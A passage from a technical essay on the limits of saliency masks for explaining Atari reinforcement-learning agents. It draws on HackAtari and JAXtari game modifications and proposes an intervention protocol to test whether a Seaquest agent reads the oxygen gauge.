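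Their objection to how people interpret saliency maps does apply to masks. Saulières treats masks as one kind of saliency map and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of such maps in reinforcement learning. A mask can show that features from the gauge's location get through, but not whether those features encode the oxygen level, the flicker or the edge of a bar.

The features can change while the mask stays the same. Suppose the policy mask is 0.9 at the gauge, and a feature there falls from 2 to 0 when the oxygen is refilled. The input to the output layer from that feature falls from 1.8 to 0, which may reverse the action, but the heat map looks the same.

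*STAR* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. The researchers altered the model's hidden state to steer its actions, then measured how much of its attention to the image fell on the object the robot was handling. That share stayed close to its original level, and the attention maps looked much the same. The model's attention is not a sigmoid mask, but the result shows that a change inside a network can affect the output without showing up in an attention map.

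Pong is the clearest example of a correct map supporting a wrong explanation. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's height to estimate the ball's. Maps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent follows the ball itself. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) tested whether agents depended on the opponent's movement by introducing a "lazy" opponent that stands still after returning the ball. PPO agents' average score fell from 16.0 in the normal game to −12.6, while human players' scores went from −13.7 to −12.2. Agents trained against the lazy opponent averaged 18.1, so the new game was not too hard to learn. A mask on the opponent's paddle would have been accurate, but a viewer could easily have concluded that the agent was watching its opponent rather than using the paddle to locate the ball.

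An agent's score can also fall after a change to the game because the changed game is unfamiliar. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to limit this problem by choosing changes that should make games easier. In a study of 15 games, human players' scores rose in 13 and fell in two. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents they tested, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. They conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. The results show that the agents depend on details that people can do without, but an easier game can still differ from what a network was trained on. Identifying the shortcut takes a more specific change, such as the lazy opponent.

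### Tools for editing the game

HackAtari changes a game by overwriting bytes in the emulated console's memory. The game then draws the altered object itself, so the picture and the rules stay consistent. The tester has to find the right byte, though. In Pong, for example, two bytes hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites one of them at every step, so a change lasts only if it is made to the other byte. HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. One variation keeps the oxygen in Seaquest at 100%.

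*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the emulator with rewritten versions of more than 45 Atari games, which run on a graphics processor and keep their state in named variables. A tester can change a variable between two steps, and the game draws the next frame from the new state. The Seaquest version has ready-made options for unlimited oxygen, no enemies and no divers.

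An agent trained in the original emulator may not play well in JAXtari, because small differences in timing and collisions can make it play worse. HackAtari is therefore the better choice for an existing Mask-Attention A3C agent, while someone training a new one could use JAXtari. PPO agents in JAXtari took an average of 32 minutes on one graphics processor to complete 10⁸ steps, the number Itaya and colleagues used. A ConvLSTM agent would probably take longer. After that much training, PPO scored over 150,000 points in Seaquest, and an agent could hardly score that high without refilling its oxygen.

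Both tools come with a measure of how much a modification changes performance:

change = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_orig − R_orig)] / |S_orig − R_orig|

Here S is the agent's score and R is the score of random play, each in the modified or the original game. This measure is useful for finding weaknesses but can't test a claim about the oxygen gauge. Suppose unlimited oxygen raises an agent's score from 6,700 to 9,000 and random play's score from 83 to 200. The change is +33%, but the agent may have scored more because it lived longer. To find out whether the agent responds to the gauge, a tester has to change the oxygen once and watch what happens next.

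### A protocol for the oxygen gauge

Itaya and colleagues' account of ordinary play contains two claims, which fit the standard form as follows:

- **Policy:** the gauge is bright on the policy mask when oxygen is low ⟹ the actor has learned to read the oxygen level from the gauge, resulting in the submarine rising when the level is low.
- **Value:** the gauge is bright on the value mask ⟹ the critic has learned to read the oxygen level from the gauge, resulting in a higher estimate when the gauge is fuller.

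The test needs an agent that regularly surfaces for oxygen. It then has five steps:

1. Play 100 episodes. In each one, stop the first time that oxygen is low, between one and five divers are on board, and the submarine is too deep to surface within the next 20 frames. Save the game state and the agent's memory.
2. Continue from that point for 20 frames without changing anything. Record the actions.
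3. Return to the saved point and run the same 20 frames under each of the three conditions below, with the same random events and the recorded actions.
4. At every frame, record the brightness of the gauge on each mask relative to the rest of that mask, the total probability of the actions that move up, and V.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction, starting with plenty of oxygen and making it low.

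The three conditions are:

- **Refill:** set the oxygen to full once, in the game state, and let it run down normally.
- **Extra bar:** leave the oxygen alone and draw a bar of the same size and brightness in an empty part of the screen.
- **Rewritten history:** refill the oxygen, and also replace the agent's memory. To make the new memory, show the network the previous 100 frames again with a full gauge drawn in each.

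Replaying the recorded actions keeps the submarine in the same place in every condition, so the frames differ only in the gauge or the extra bar. The tester can let the agent act freely in a separate run to check that it changes direction. Changing the oxygen only once also avoids repeated interventions, which Atrey and colleagues expect to work poorly on agents with memory.

The limits on divers remove other reasons to surface. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) explains that surfacing with a diver on board earns points and a full supply of oxygen, and surfacing with six earns a bonus. The paper counts oxygen below 16 units as low, which would be a reasonable threshold here. The depth requirement prevents a real refill during the test, a possibility that the gauge experiment by Itaya and colleagues may not have ruled out.

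The claims predict these differences from the unchanged run:

| Measurement | Refill | Extra bar |
|---|---|---|
| Policy mask on the gauge | Darker | No change |
| Value mask on the gauge | Bright along more of it | No change |
| Probability of moving up | At least 0.2 lower | No change |
| V | Higher, in line with actual returns | No change |

The last prediction needs a separate measurement, because extra oxygen may be worth little to an agent that can easily surface. The tester should continue the game freely from the saved point, several times with the refill and several times without, and compare the average discounted returns. If the refill adds 2 points to the average, V should rise by about 2.

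One hundred episodes should be enough to measure the change in the agent's action. If the change in the probability of moving up has a standard deviation of 0.4 between episodes, the 95% margin of error is about 0.08. With 30 episodes, the number Blüml and colleagues used for each game and agent, it would be 0.14. The 20 frames of one episode count as one observation because they are so similar. This test covers only one trained agent, and a claim about Mask-Attention A3C in general would require testing several.

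The policy claim fails if the drop in the probability of moving up is clearly less than 0.2. For example, an average drop of 0.10, with an uncertainty range from 0.02 to 0.18, would refute it even if the policy mask went dark exactly as predicted. The value claim fails if the refill increases the actual returns but not V. Both claims fail if the extra bar has as much effect as the refill, since the agent would then be reacting to any new bar on the screen.

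If the policy claim fails, the rewritten history helps to explain why. Oxygen runs down steadily, so an agent with memory could rise after a certain time instead of reading the gauge. In ordinary play the two methods look the same, just as following the ball and following the opponent's paddle do in Pong. Here they come apart:

| What the actor uses | Probability of moving up just after the refill | 20 frames later | With rewritten history |
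|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge in the current frame | Falls | Still lower | Falls at once |
| The gauge over several frames | Little change | Lower | Falls at once |
| The time since it last surfaced | No change | No change | No change |

The same runs can test the claim about timing. The run with the rewritten history shows the level at which each output settles when the agent has no memory of low oxygen. The tester then counts how many frames each output takes to get halfway to that level after an ordinary refill. If Itaya and colleagues are right, the policy mask and the probability of moving up should reach the halfway point in the first frame, and the value mask and V should reach it several frames later. If the action takes as long as the value mask, as it seemed to in their own sequence, the claim is wrong for that agent.
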